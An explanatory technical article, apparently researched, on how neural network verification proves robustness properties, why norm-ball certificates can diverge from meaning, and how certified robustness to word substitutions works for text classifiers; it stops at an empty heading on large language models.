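# The gap between norm-bounded robustness proofs and safety properties about meaning

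## The parts of a formal safety property

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves across a whole set of inputs, including those nobody has tested. The field began with networks that control machines such as aircraft, and grew after researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image could make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history. Most proofs in the field still concern small numerical changes to inputs. People who worry about language models want a different kind of guarantee, such as that a model "never gives weapons uplift", where uplift means how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

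Both kinds of requirement fit one template: for every input in an input set, the output passes an output condition. In symbols,

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P(x) is true exactly when x belongs to the input set, and Q is the test that every output must pass. Cordeiro and colleagues call P the precondition and Q the postcondition. A counterexample is an input for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails, and a single one refutes the property. A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated probability of error, that the output condition holds over the input set. It gives no information about inputs outside P, or about any feature of the output that Q leaves out.

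### Image robustness

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The most common property in the field takes one picture from a test set and requires that small changes to the picture do not change its label. A norm measures the size of a change by turning the list of differences into a single number. The usual norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest absolute difference. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε, the radius, of the original. Under ℓ∞ it is a box, in which each number can rise or fall by up to ε independently of the others.

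The output condition compares the network's raw scores for the classes. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) require that no other class scores higher than the true one anywhere in the ball.

For example, a classifier with two inputs, a and b, computes the score 2a - b - 0.5 and answers "yes" when the score is positive. At the point (0.6, 0.3), the score is 1.2 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.4. The score falls when a drops and when b rises, so if each coordinate can move by up to 0.1, the lowest score is at the corner (0.5, 0.4), where it equals 0.1. Every point in the box therefore gets the answer "yes", and the label is certified for a radius of 0.1. With a radius of 0.2, the worst corner is (0.4, 0.5), where the score is -0.2, so the certificate fails. For a radius of ε, the lowest score is 0.4 - 3ε, so the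 label is safe for any radius below about 0.133.

This calculation does not depend on what a and b stand for. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore class robustness as a geometric property, defined "without any appeal to its possible semantic meaning". Whether closeness in a norm corresponds to sameness of meaning is a separate, empirical question.

Some formal safety properties do have meaning built in. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network receives five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Under one of the rules written by the system's engineers, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The engineers could define "directly ahead" as an interval of angles because the input already included an angle. A prompt contains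 no number that could be used in the same way to define "asks for help with a weapon".

### What a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that looks for a certificate or a counterexample. Its query normally describes the counterexample: an input inside the input set whose output fails the condition. SAT, short for satisfiable, therefore means that such an input exists and the property is false, while UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two. In the example above, the query for radius 0.2 is SAT, with (0.4, 0.5) as the witness, and the query for radius 0.1 is UNSAT. A verifier may also run out of time or return "unknown", which leaves undecided whether the property holds.

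A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers UNSAT. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Complete verifiers compute the worst case exactly, usually by splitting the problem into smaller pieces. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that this exact computation is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers compute only a lower bound on the worst-case score, which takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the network is certified as robust, but if it is negative, the network may still be robust.

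*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to prove robustness. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. A leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties and still timed out on 2,994. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate. For one of the networks, which classifies small colour photographs, it was 66% at a radius of 2/255 (1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale), against an ordinary accuracy of 84%. At 8/255, a network of the same design had a certified accuracy of only 35%.

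A certificate can also be wrong because the verifier is unsound. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found counterexamples in the rounded network to properties certified for the exact one. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or omitted a required counterexample; the winner did so once. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the witness, but an UNSAT answer has no comparable check unless the tool also outputs its proof. Ladner and colleagues name proof output as a longer-term goal for the competition.

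Interval bound propagation needs the least computation of the incomplete methods. It passes the lower and upper limits of every input through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds constants, the midpoint of the range goes through as usual, and the half-width is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, the method applies the function to both limits. In the example, the midpoint is 0.4 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a range from 0.1 to 0.7. This range is exact because there is only one layer. In deeper networks the ranges are still sound, but they grow too wide to be as useful because the method does not track how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both equal a, and a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only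 places it between -0.2 and 0.2. Gowal and colleagues put the computation at about two ordinary runs of the network, which is low enough to use the bounds during training. Training then adjusts the network so that the bounds become tight. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, they cut the share of test images without a certificate from 19.32% to 8.05%. However, according to De Palma, networks trained on such bounds alone do worse on ordinary inputs.

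Randomized smoothing does not require access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original classifier. Two nearby inputs produce clouds of noisy copies that largely overlap, so their votes cannot differ much. Suppose 90% of the copies of a picture vote "cat", and the noise is wide enough that moving the picture by a distance r can shift any label's share by at most 15 percentage points. Then "cat" keeps at least 75% of the vote everywhere within r, and the label cannot change. Since a finite sample only estimates the true shares, the certificate has a small, stated probability of error. De Palma adds that the method works best for changes measured by straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm.

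### VNN-LIB and the verification competitions

Most verifiers accept queries written in a common language, VNN-LIB, with the network in a separate file. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, argue that research has concentrated on local robustness (robustness around a given input) and that the language's original design reflects this. By their account, a query in the first version contains little more than a range for each input and output and a comparison of one output with others. It could refer to only one network. Queries could also be very long. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

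Daggitt (2025) announced a second version that December, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out its theory in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A query can now refer to several networks, to several copies of the same network and to values in hidden layers. Copies allow a query to express relational properties, which compare two or more runs of a system. One example is the requirement that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The new version also adds a number type called "real", which a query can use to explicitly permit the verifier to ignore rounding. The conditions are still comparisons between sums and products of entries in arrays of numbers, so "harmful" can appear in a query only if something has already turned harmfulness into a number.

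One existing benchmark does roughly this for pictures. A network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The proof accounts for what the picture shows only through the second network's estimate, so if that network misjudges distances, the proof can be valid even when the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

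The annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020 and is the best available guide to what the field proves. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 and the extended track had 6, and every regular benchmark came with a version in the new language. Eight of the 24 regular benchmarks perturb the pixels of test images. The others cover applications such as aircraft advice, power grids, database systems and controllers for robots, but the input set is still typically a box, meaning a range for each input number. For instance, a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components includes robustness to sensor readings that shift by 5% to 40%.

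The tools now handle problems of this kind well. The winner of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the rest. However, the largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while language models commonly have billions. Transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, are also especially hard to verify, so one benchmark of image-classifying transformers uses two networks that were shrunk to about 70,000 parameters each.

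### Tokens and embeddings

Text poses another obstacle besides size, because a string cannot be changed slightly in the sense that a picture can. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a number that serves only as a label. Raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 makes it slightly brighter, while adding 1 to a token's number gives whatever token happens to come next in the list. The smallest possible change to a token string is to replace, insert or delete a whole token, and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

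Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, which is a list of numbers. These numbers can change by small amounts such as 0.01, so a standard verifier can check a norm ball around an embedding. However, the vocabulary occupies only a finite number of points in this space, and almost every other point in the ball corresponds to no token. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap and illustrate it with an input that can only be "Yes" or "No", coded as 1.0 and 0.0 or the reverse. Verifiers usually let the input range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. A proof over the interval covers both real answers, but a failure at 0.97 does not show whether the property fails for either of them. Listing the permitted values one by one would be exact, but each added value drastically increases the computation required, and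 a vocabulary has many thousands of entries.

The competition's only described text benchmark, safeNLP, uses embeddings of whole sentences. The sentences are questions from two collections, one about whether the user is talking to a machine and one about medicine. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its generated rewordings. The property requires a classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. With 1,080 instances, safeNLP is the largest benchmark in the regular track, but the network being verified has two layers and about 4,000 parameters, and it classifies sentences rather than generating them. The proof does not cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

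### "Never gives weapons uplift" in the template

The following table sets the uplift rule beside the two properties that verifiers already handle.

| Part | Image robustness | Aircraft rule | "Never gives weapons uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input set | All pictures within ε of one picture | Ranges for five measurements | Every prompt, or every prompt on certain subjects |
| Output condition | The label stays the same | The advice is not "clear of conflict" | No answer adds to what the recipient can do towards a weapon |
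| Recipient | Not needed | Not needed | Whoever receives the answer |
| Baseline | Not needed | Not needed | What that person could do without the model |

The input set is in one respect the easiest part to specify, because "every token string that the model accepts" defines it exactly. The set is finite but far too large to check prompt by prompt: a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. Restricting it to prompts about a topic such as nerve agents would make it smaller, but membership would then depend on what a prompt means, so the set would no longer have an exact definition.

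The output condition has no formal definition. Even the word "never" needs a precise definition, because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt in many ways. The property must either cover every answer that has any chance of appearing or limit the probability of a bad one. Someone could also assemble a dangerous procedure from several answers that are each harmless alone, and a test applied to one output at a time would miss this.

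The template's condition, Q(f(x)), has no place for the recipient or the baseline. The same text can pass for a trained chemist and fail for a beginner, because it may contain a detail that the chemist already knows and the beginner lacks. The condition has to become something like Q(f(x), r, B), where r describes the recipient and B describes what is available without the model, such as libraries, search engines, other models and expert friends. Neither r nor B has a formal definition at the start, and B changes over time. If a new textbook includes the missing detail, the model's answer may stop counting as uplift even though the model has not changed. Unlike a robustness certificate, a certificate for the rule would have to state its date and the recipient it assumes.

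A proof with current tools requires replacing each undefined part with something computable, such as a norm ball for "prompts that mean the same" or a classifier's score for "harmful". The certificate then holds for the substitutes, and its relevance to weapons depends on how well they match the parts they replace.

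## Checking whether a distance between inputs tracks meaning

Most robustness proofs use a norm ball to represent inputs that mean the same thing. Images are the best place to test whether this works, because norm-based proofs are most mature there and people can usually tell at a glance whether a picture still shows the same thing. The proofs assume that a change that is small under the chosen measure does not alter the input's true class, which a verifier cannot check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly.

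### Two kinds of error inside a norm ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the assumption with the help of a labelling oracle. This is an idealised function O that gives every possible input its true label, or a "garbage" label if the input shows nothing recognisable. For handwritten digits, the oracle stands for what people would answer. Let f be the classifier, x a picture that it labels correctly, and x* another picture within distance ε of x. Two things can then go wrong:

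- x* is a sensitivity example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The classifier's label changes, and the definition takes for granted that the true label does not.
- x* is an invariance example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), where O(x*) is a real label and not garbage. The true label changes and the classifier's does not.

A robustness certificate rules out every sensitivity example in the ball. However, if the ball contains a picture with a different true label, the same certificate proves that the classifier mislabels that picture.

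*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It has no sensitivity examples, but it is useless. The paper's second case is closer to practice. It uses MNIST, the standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, in which nearly all pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel then have almost no effect, because few pixels cross the threshold. But someone can add grey strokes to a 1 until people read it as a 4, and the thresholding deletes those strokes before classification. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical in this way.

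### Why a perfect distance is as hard as the task

A distance is aligned with the oracle, in the definition of Tramèr and colleagues, if every picture is closer to all pictures that share its label than to any picture with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A distance is misaligned if it violates the condition even once, and pixel norms violate it easily. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then separately add random noise to the original. The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but the noise is imperceptible.

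When the distance is misaligned at x, every certified radius is either too small or too large. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. Because of the misalignment, some picture with the same label as x lies farther away than ε*(x). A certificate with a radius smaller than ε*(x) doesn't cover that picture, so the classifier may still mislabel it. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains a picture with a different true label, which the certified classifier mislabels.

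Could someone find a better distance? Their Lemma 4 proves that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. For digits, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an aligned distance is available. Store ten correctly labelled pictures, one for each digit.
2. Take any new picture of a digit, for example a 7. It has the same true label as the stored 7 and a different one from the other nine.
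3. By alignment, the new picture is closer to the stored 7 than to any of the other nine.
4. The rule "give the label of the nearest stored picture" therefore answers 7. The same argument works for every digit, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.

Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance between two pictures, which is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

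Anyone with an aligned distance would therefore not need the network. The lemma concerns a distance that works everywhere, so it does not make every norm-based certificate worthless. A certificate for one ball needs only a radius below ε*(x). But ε*(x) depends on the oracle, so setting the radius still requires a judgment about what the pictures show.

### How often people disagreed with a certified classifier

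Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could be made robust at large radii. Their automatic method takes a test picture and searches the training pictures of other digits for the closest match, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, small shifts, shears and resizing. It then makes the test picture more like that match without changing any pixel by more than the radius. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

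Forty people each labelled 100 pictures, half of them unmodified. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new label. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified pictures, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so confusion about ordinary digits does not explain the results.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Label changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 0% |
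| Automatic | 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic | 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made | 0.4 | 88% |

A second automatic method could change a pixel by any amount but tried to change as few pixels as possible. It succeeded on 55% of pictures, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

The researchers then ran a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the automatic examples for that radius, its output matched the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the hand-made examples it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. These figures are close to what the table would lead us to expect, because the network almost never changed its answer and so was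 wrong about as often as people changed theirs. The proof is mathematically correct, but the ball it covers includes pictures of other digits.

The 88% is the success rate of deliberate attempts and does not measure how much of the ball shows another digit. This distinction matters little for a certificate, because a certificate covers every point in the ball.

Training for robustness also made this kind of error more common. Among the automatic examples at 0.3 that changed people's labels, an ordinary network gave people's new label for 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of 0.3 gave it for none. Networks trained for larger radii made more of these errors, and even those trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

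A simplified version of the paper's theoretical model illustrates why standard accuracy tests do not reveal the problem. Each input has a feature a, equal to +0.5 or -0.5, whose sign is the true label. It also has a feature b, equal to +1 or -1, which is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world. Suppose cleaning up the dataset has removed unusual cases, so b matches the label 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only b is 99% accurate on this dataset. It also keeps that accuracy under any change of up to 0.99, because a change that small cannot flip the sign of b. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can flip the sign of a, which changes the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play the role of b for the digit 8.

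If people know that some features are irrelevant, they can vary those features during training. Tramèr and colleagues did so with small rotations and shifts. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, though those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network. Researchers can also train networks directly on invariance examples, which need correct labels. For *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labeled 500 such examples.

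Later evidence suggests that the problem also affects colour photographs, at much smaller radii. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with its standard radius of 8/255. Attacks fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and the model GPT-4 classified the altered pictures, and 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the picture now appeared to show that class. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered pictures, assuming they would correctly classify every picture that the network did. The exact figures are uncertain because the only human raters were three team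 members. If the figures are roughly correct, a network with a perfect robustness score at 8/255 would give some pictures labels that people reject.

### Certificates for rotation, colour and lighting

One improvement is to describe changes in terms that people understand, such as the angle of a rotation. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) do this with Semantify-NN, a tool they present in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. For rotation, they add layers in front of the classifier that take an angle and return the rotated picture. The combined network has the angle as its only input, so an ordinary verifier can check a range of angles. The same method works for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast. Shifting a picture by whole pixels or covering part of it with a square can produce only finitely many pictures, so they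 check each one.

Rotation is difficult to certify because each pixel depends on the angle in a highly non-linear way. Verifiers that approximate a network with straight-line bounds also cover every blend of the pictures in the input set, and a blend of several rotations can look like a different class. These verifiers therefore cannot certify a wide range of angles in one pass, even if the network labels every rotated picture correctly. Splitting the range into small intervals solves most of this problem. On one MNIST network, it raised the average certified rotation from 0.6 degrees to 46 degrees, while a search for failures found them at 51 degrees on average. Two networks for colour photographs reached only 11 and 15 degrees.

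The gain over norm balls is large. For a network that classifies traffic signs, the average certified change in hue was about 139 degrees on the 360-degree colour wheel. With hue changes converted into a box of pixel values, the same kind of verifier certified less than one degree, because the box also contains many pictures that no change of hue could produce.

Someone has to judge which changes preserve meaning and set a limit for each. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, and shifting the hue by 120 degrees turns red into green, which may matter on a traffic sign. A person has to set these limits because the verifier only calculates how far the label stays constant. When Tramèr and colleagues later used rotations of up to 20 degrees to build their examples, they had people check that the digits had kept their labels and discarded those that had not. The list of changes is also incomplete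 by design, so a certificate for rotation gives no guarantee about, for example, a change of handwriting.

### Semantic distance between labels

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, put meaning into the output condition instead. Mistaking a dog for a cat is usually less serious than mistaking it for a truck, so they assign a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels. If i is the true label and P(j|x) is the probability that the network gives to label j, the condition is

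Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x) ≤ 0.23

The distances come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Cat and dog are 0.13 apart, dog and truck 0.26, and automobile and truck 0.00. Some values are odd. For example, a bird is closer to a frog (0.08) than a cat is to a dog. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.23 by hand because it separates animals from vehicles in the data. Any two animals, or any two vehicles, are at most 0.22 apart, while an animal and a vehicle are at least 0.26 apart.

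With this condition, they verified 93.5% of test pictures for one network and 84.3% for another. However, the condition is weaker than it looks because it only limits an average. Suppose a network shown a dog gives "truck" a probability of 85% and "dog" 15%. The expected distance is 0.85 × 0.26 = 0.22, so the picture passes even though the network's answer is "truck".

Meaning here depends on WordNet's hierarchy and a human-chosen threshold. The input set is still a norm ball, so invariance examples remain possible. Qin and colleagues would have preferred to cover all "reasonable" inputs but found that set too difficult to define. Five years later, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) described specifications as largely dependent on human design and the quality of expert-written ones as unclear. Its method derives specifications from reference algorithms, which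 exist for tasks such as managing computer network congestion but not for deciding whether a photograph shows a dog.

### Activation patterns as specifications

A third approach uses the network's internal state to define the input set. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that writing a proper specification over inputs by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution" to the task. Lemma 4 proves something close to this for distances. For each digit, they list the neurons that are active on at least 99% of its training pictures and those that are inactive on at least 99%. This list is the digit's activation pattern, and the input set contains every input that produces it.

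For the digit 1, a verifier proved that every input with the pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any known picture. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1 (84%). Norm balls around the training pictures would cover none of them, because two pictures of the same digit differ by much more than the radii that verifiers can usually certify. Raising the requirement from 99% to 100% of training pictures leaves fewer neurons in the pattern and increases its coverage to 1,124 test pictures. But the verifier could then rule out only two of the nine wrong labels for a sample picture, even within a radius of 0.2.

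The proof shows that the network assigns the label 1 to inputs it represents like a 1, but not that those inputs really are 1s. If the network relies on a misleading feature, such as b in the earlier example, its activation patterns may contain the same mistake. Human judgment is involved in labelling the training pictures and in comparing the patterns with labelled test pictures. Across the ten patterns, 24 test pictures followed the pattern for a different digit from their label. Geng and colleagues also show a picture labelled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1, and suggest that in such cases the label may be wrong.

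In a follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) broadened the patterns by removing neurons that the proof does not need, but the patterns still depend on the network. In one illustration from the ACAS Xu aircraft system, norm balls around three reference points covered 4% of the region of inputs that should produce the advice "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and the reduced version of that pattern covered 32%. The team could estimate minimal patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but could not verify them.

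### When a norm ball is a fair minimal test

Defenders of norm balls can reply that nobody meant them as a full account of meaning. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" and agree that robustness there does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They value the setting because it is exact enough for an experiment to refute a claim, and because a network that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Even Jacobsen and colleagues consider robustness within a norm ball a useful benchmark.

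The reply is right as long as the radius is smaller than ε*(x). Every picture in the ball then either has the same true label as x or is unrecognisable, so the network is wrong if it gives a recognisable picture a different label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) makes this argument for nearly black-and-white images such as MNIST digits. A change of about 0.1 per pixel is too small to turn one class of these images into another, so a network that fails within that radius is not robust.

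The reply fails once the radius exceeds ε*(x). The ball then contains a picture with another true label, so a perfect classifier would change its answer there and fail the test. Passing is no longer necessary for being correct, and a network can pass only by making a mistake. For many MNIST digits, the evidence puts ε*(x) somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, since people changed their labels on about a quarter of the hand-made examples at 0.3. Gowal and colleagues certified about 92% of test digits at that radius, so some of those certificates probably cover pictures of other digits. At 0.5, no classifier can pass for all ten digits, because changing every pixel to mid-grey stays within the limit and the balls around all digits therefore contain the same grey picture.

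*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes reporting a model's robustness at every radius, so that comparisons between models don't depend on one arbitrary choice. People still have to find the radius beyond which the label should change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification and describes neither of the norms it uses as a perfect model of human perception. Someone judging a certificate can therefore ask for the kind of evidence Tramèr and colleagues collected, which is how people judge inputs deliberately altered, within the certified radius, to change their meaning. For text, even the smallest radius needs this check, because inserting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

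## Proving robustness to word substitutions

A certificate for text has to state exactly which changes it allows. The most studied approach lets an attacker replace words but not insert or delete them. Each word has a synonym set, which lists the words that may replace it. The proof has four steps:

1. Build a synonym set for each word in the text, with the word itself as one of the options.
2. Define the input set as all texts that result from choosing one option for each word.
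3. Calculate a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels across the whole input set.
4. Certify the text if the bound is positive, and report the certified accuracy over many test texts.

The input set is usually far too large to check text by text. A 100-word text with five options per word has 5^100 variants, or about 8 × 10^69.

A simple classifier shows how a proof can avoid listing them. Suppose it gives every word a fixed score, adds the scores and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. For the review "wonderful slow film", the options might be:

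| Word | Options and scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | wonderful 1.4, great 1.2, fine 0.9 | 0.9 |
| slow | slow -0.5, unhurried -0.2, sluggish -0.8 | -0.8 |
| film | film 0.1, picture 0.1, movie 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original review scores 1.0. Because the total is a sum, the worst variant uses the lowest-scoring word in every position. That variant is "fine sluggish movie", which scores 0.9 - 0.8 + 0.0 = 0.1. This is still positive, so finding the three minima is enough to certify all 27 combinations. For the 100-word text, the same method needs only 500 scores.

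### Intervals around word vectors

In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so adding up separate minima no longer works. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use interval bound propagation instead. For each position in the text, they take the embeddings of all the allowed words and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed word's embedding, and they propagate the boxes through the network.

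Gowal and colleagues had already worked out the bounds for layers with fixed weights. Language networks also multiply varying quantities by each other, so Jia and colleagues added rules for two more kinds of layer:

- An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory, which it multiplies by "gates" that control how much to retain. The extremes of a product always occur at the extremes of its factors. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and a memory value between -1 and 2, the four corner products are -0.2, 0.4, -0.8 and 1.6, so the result lies between -0.8 and 1.6.
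- An attention layer gives each word a weight that depends on how its relevance score compares with the scores of the other words. The weight is largest when the word's own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

These bounds prove almost nothing about a normally trained network, so certified training minimises a mixture of the ordinary error and the upper bound on the worst-case error. Jia and colleagues start with each box shrunk to a point and gradually enlarge it during training. The network also learns to transform the embeddings so that each word's allowed substitutes fit tightly into a box. Without this transformation, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%.

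They tested the method on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A typical IMDB review had about 10^31 variants. They used a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines altered texts in search of an error, to get an upper bound on robustness. Under this attack, normally trained networks were correct on only 8% of IMDB reviews and 41% of SNLI examples, while networks with certified training were correct on 75% of each.

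| Task | Training | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Normal | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Random substitutions added | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true share of texts on which a network withstands every combination of substitutions lies between the last two columns. Certified training narrows that range to at most three percentage points, but it lowers ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

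Testing a network only with an attack can greatly overstate its robustness. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using input sets small enough to check exhaustively. They allowed up to three substitutions per sentence, either synonyms or typing errors that replace a character with a neighbouring key. A network trained against typing errors was correct on 74.9% of short film reviews under a standard attack, but on only 25.8% when the researchers tried every variant. A network with certified training scored 73.1% on both tests. Certified training made much less difference for synonyms, which produce far fewer variants. Accuracy under the exhaustive check was 76.5% with it and 74.6% without.

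A box around each word allows every word to change at once, so it covers more than necessary when only a few words may change. Huang and colleagues take the change in the embeddings from each single substitution, multiply it by the number of substitutions allowed, and cover all weighted averages of the results. If two substitutions are allowed and they cause changes d₁ and d₂, their combined change d₁ + d₂ is the average of 2d₁ and 2d₂, so it lies inside this smaller region.

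### SAFER and voting over synonym neighbourhoods

Interval methods need the network's weights and a rule for every type of layer. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, which needs only the network's outputs. It could therefore certify BERT, a pretrained transformer that interval methods could not handle.

Besides its synonym set, each word x has a neighbourhood of up to 100 related words. The classifier makes thousands of copies of a text, replaces every word with a random member of its neighbourhood, and returns the label that wins the vote. The certificate rests on how far the neighbourhoods of synonyms overlap:

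1. Let q(x) be the smallest share of x's neighbourhood that also belongs to the neighbourhood of one of its synonyms. If every synonym of "film" shares at least 95 of its 100 neighbours, q(film) = 0.95.
2. The random choices are independent. A random copy of the original text is therefore also a possible copy of the altered text with a probability of at least the product of q(x) over all the words.
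3. Synonyms have neighbourhoods of equal size, so each shared copy is equally likely under both texts and contributes equally to both votes. Only the remaining copies can make a difference, and their share is at most Q = 1 - ∏ q(x).
4. In the worst case, the winning label loses a share Q of the vote and the runner-up gains it. The label cannot change if its lead is greater than 2Q.

With three words and an overlap of 0.95 each, Q is 1 - 0.95³ = 0.143. The lead must exceed 0.285, so a vote of 70% to 30% is enough. With 100 such words, Q is 0.994 and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Long reviews can still be certified because complete overlap is common. Ye and colleagues draw each neighbourhood from the words that a chain of synonyms connects to x. If fewer than 100 words are connected in this way, they all share the same neighbourhood, so q(x) = 1.

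They also prove that the vote shares alone cannot give a better bound. In practice, they estimate the shares from 5,000 copies and accept a 1% chance of error, which raises the required lead by about 4.6 percentage points for a two-label task.

With smoothing, BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, even if the attacker can change every word. Without smoothing, its ordinary accuracy was 91%, but one attack reduced it to 20.1%. With the same type of convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews and the method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74%. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.92% and the method of Jia and colleagues only 14.00%.

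The 79.74% is higher than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported themselves, but Ye and colleagues used a different rule for choosing synonyms and a different sample of reviews. Certified accuracies from two papers are therefore comparable only if the synonym sets match.

### Certificates for large language models

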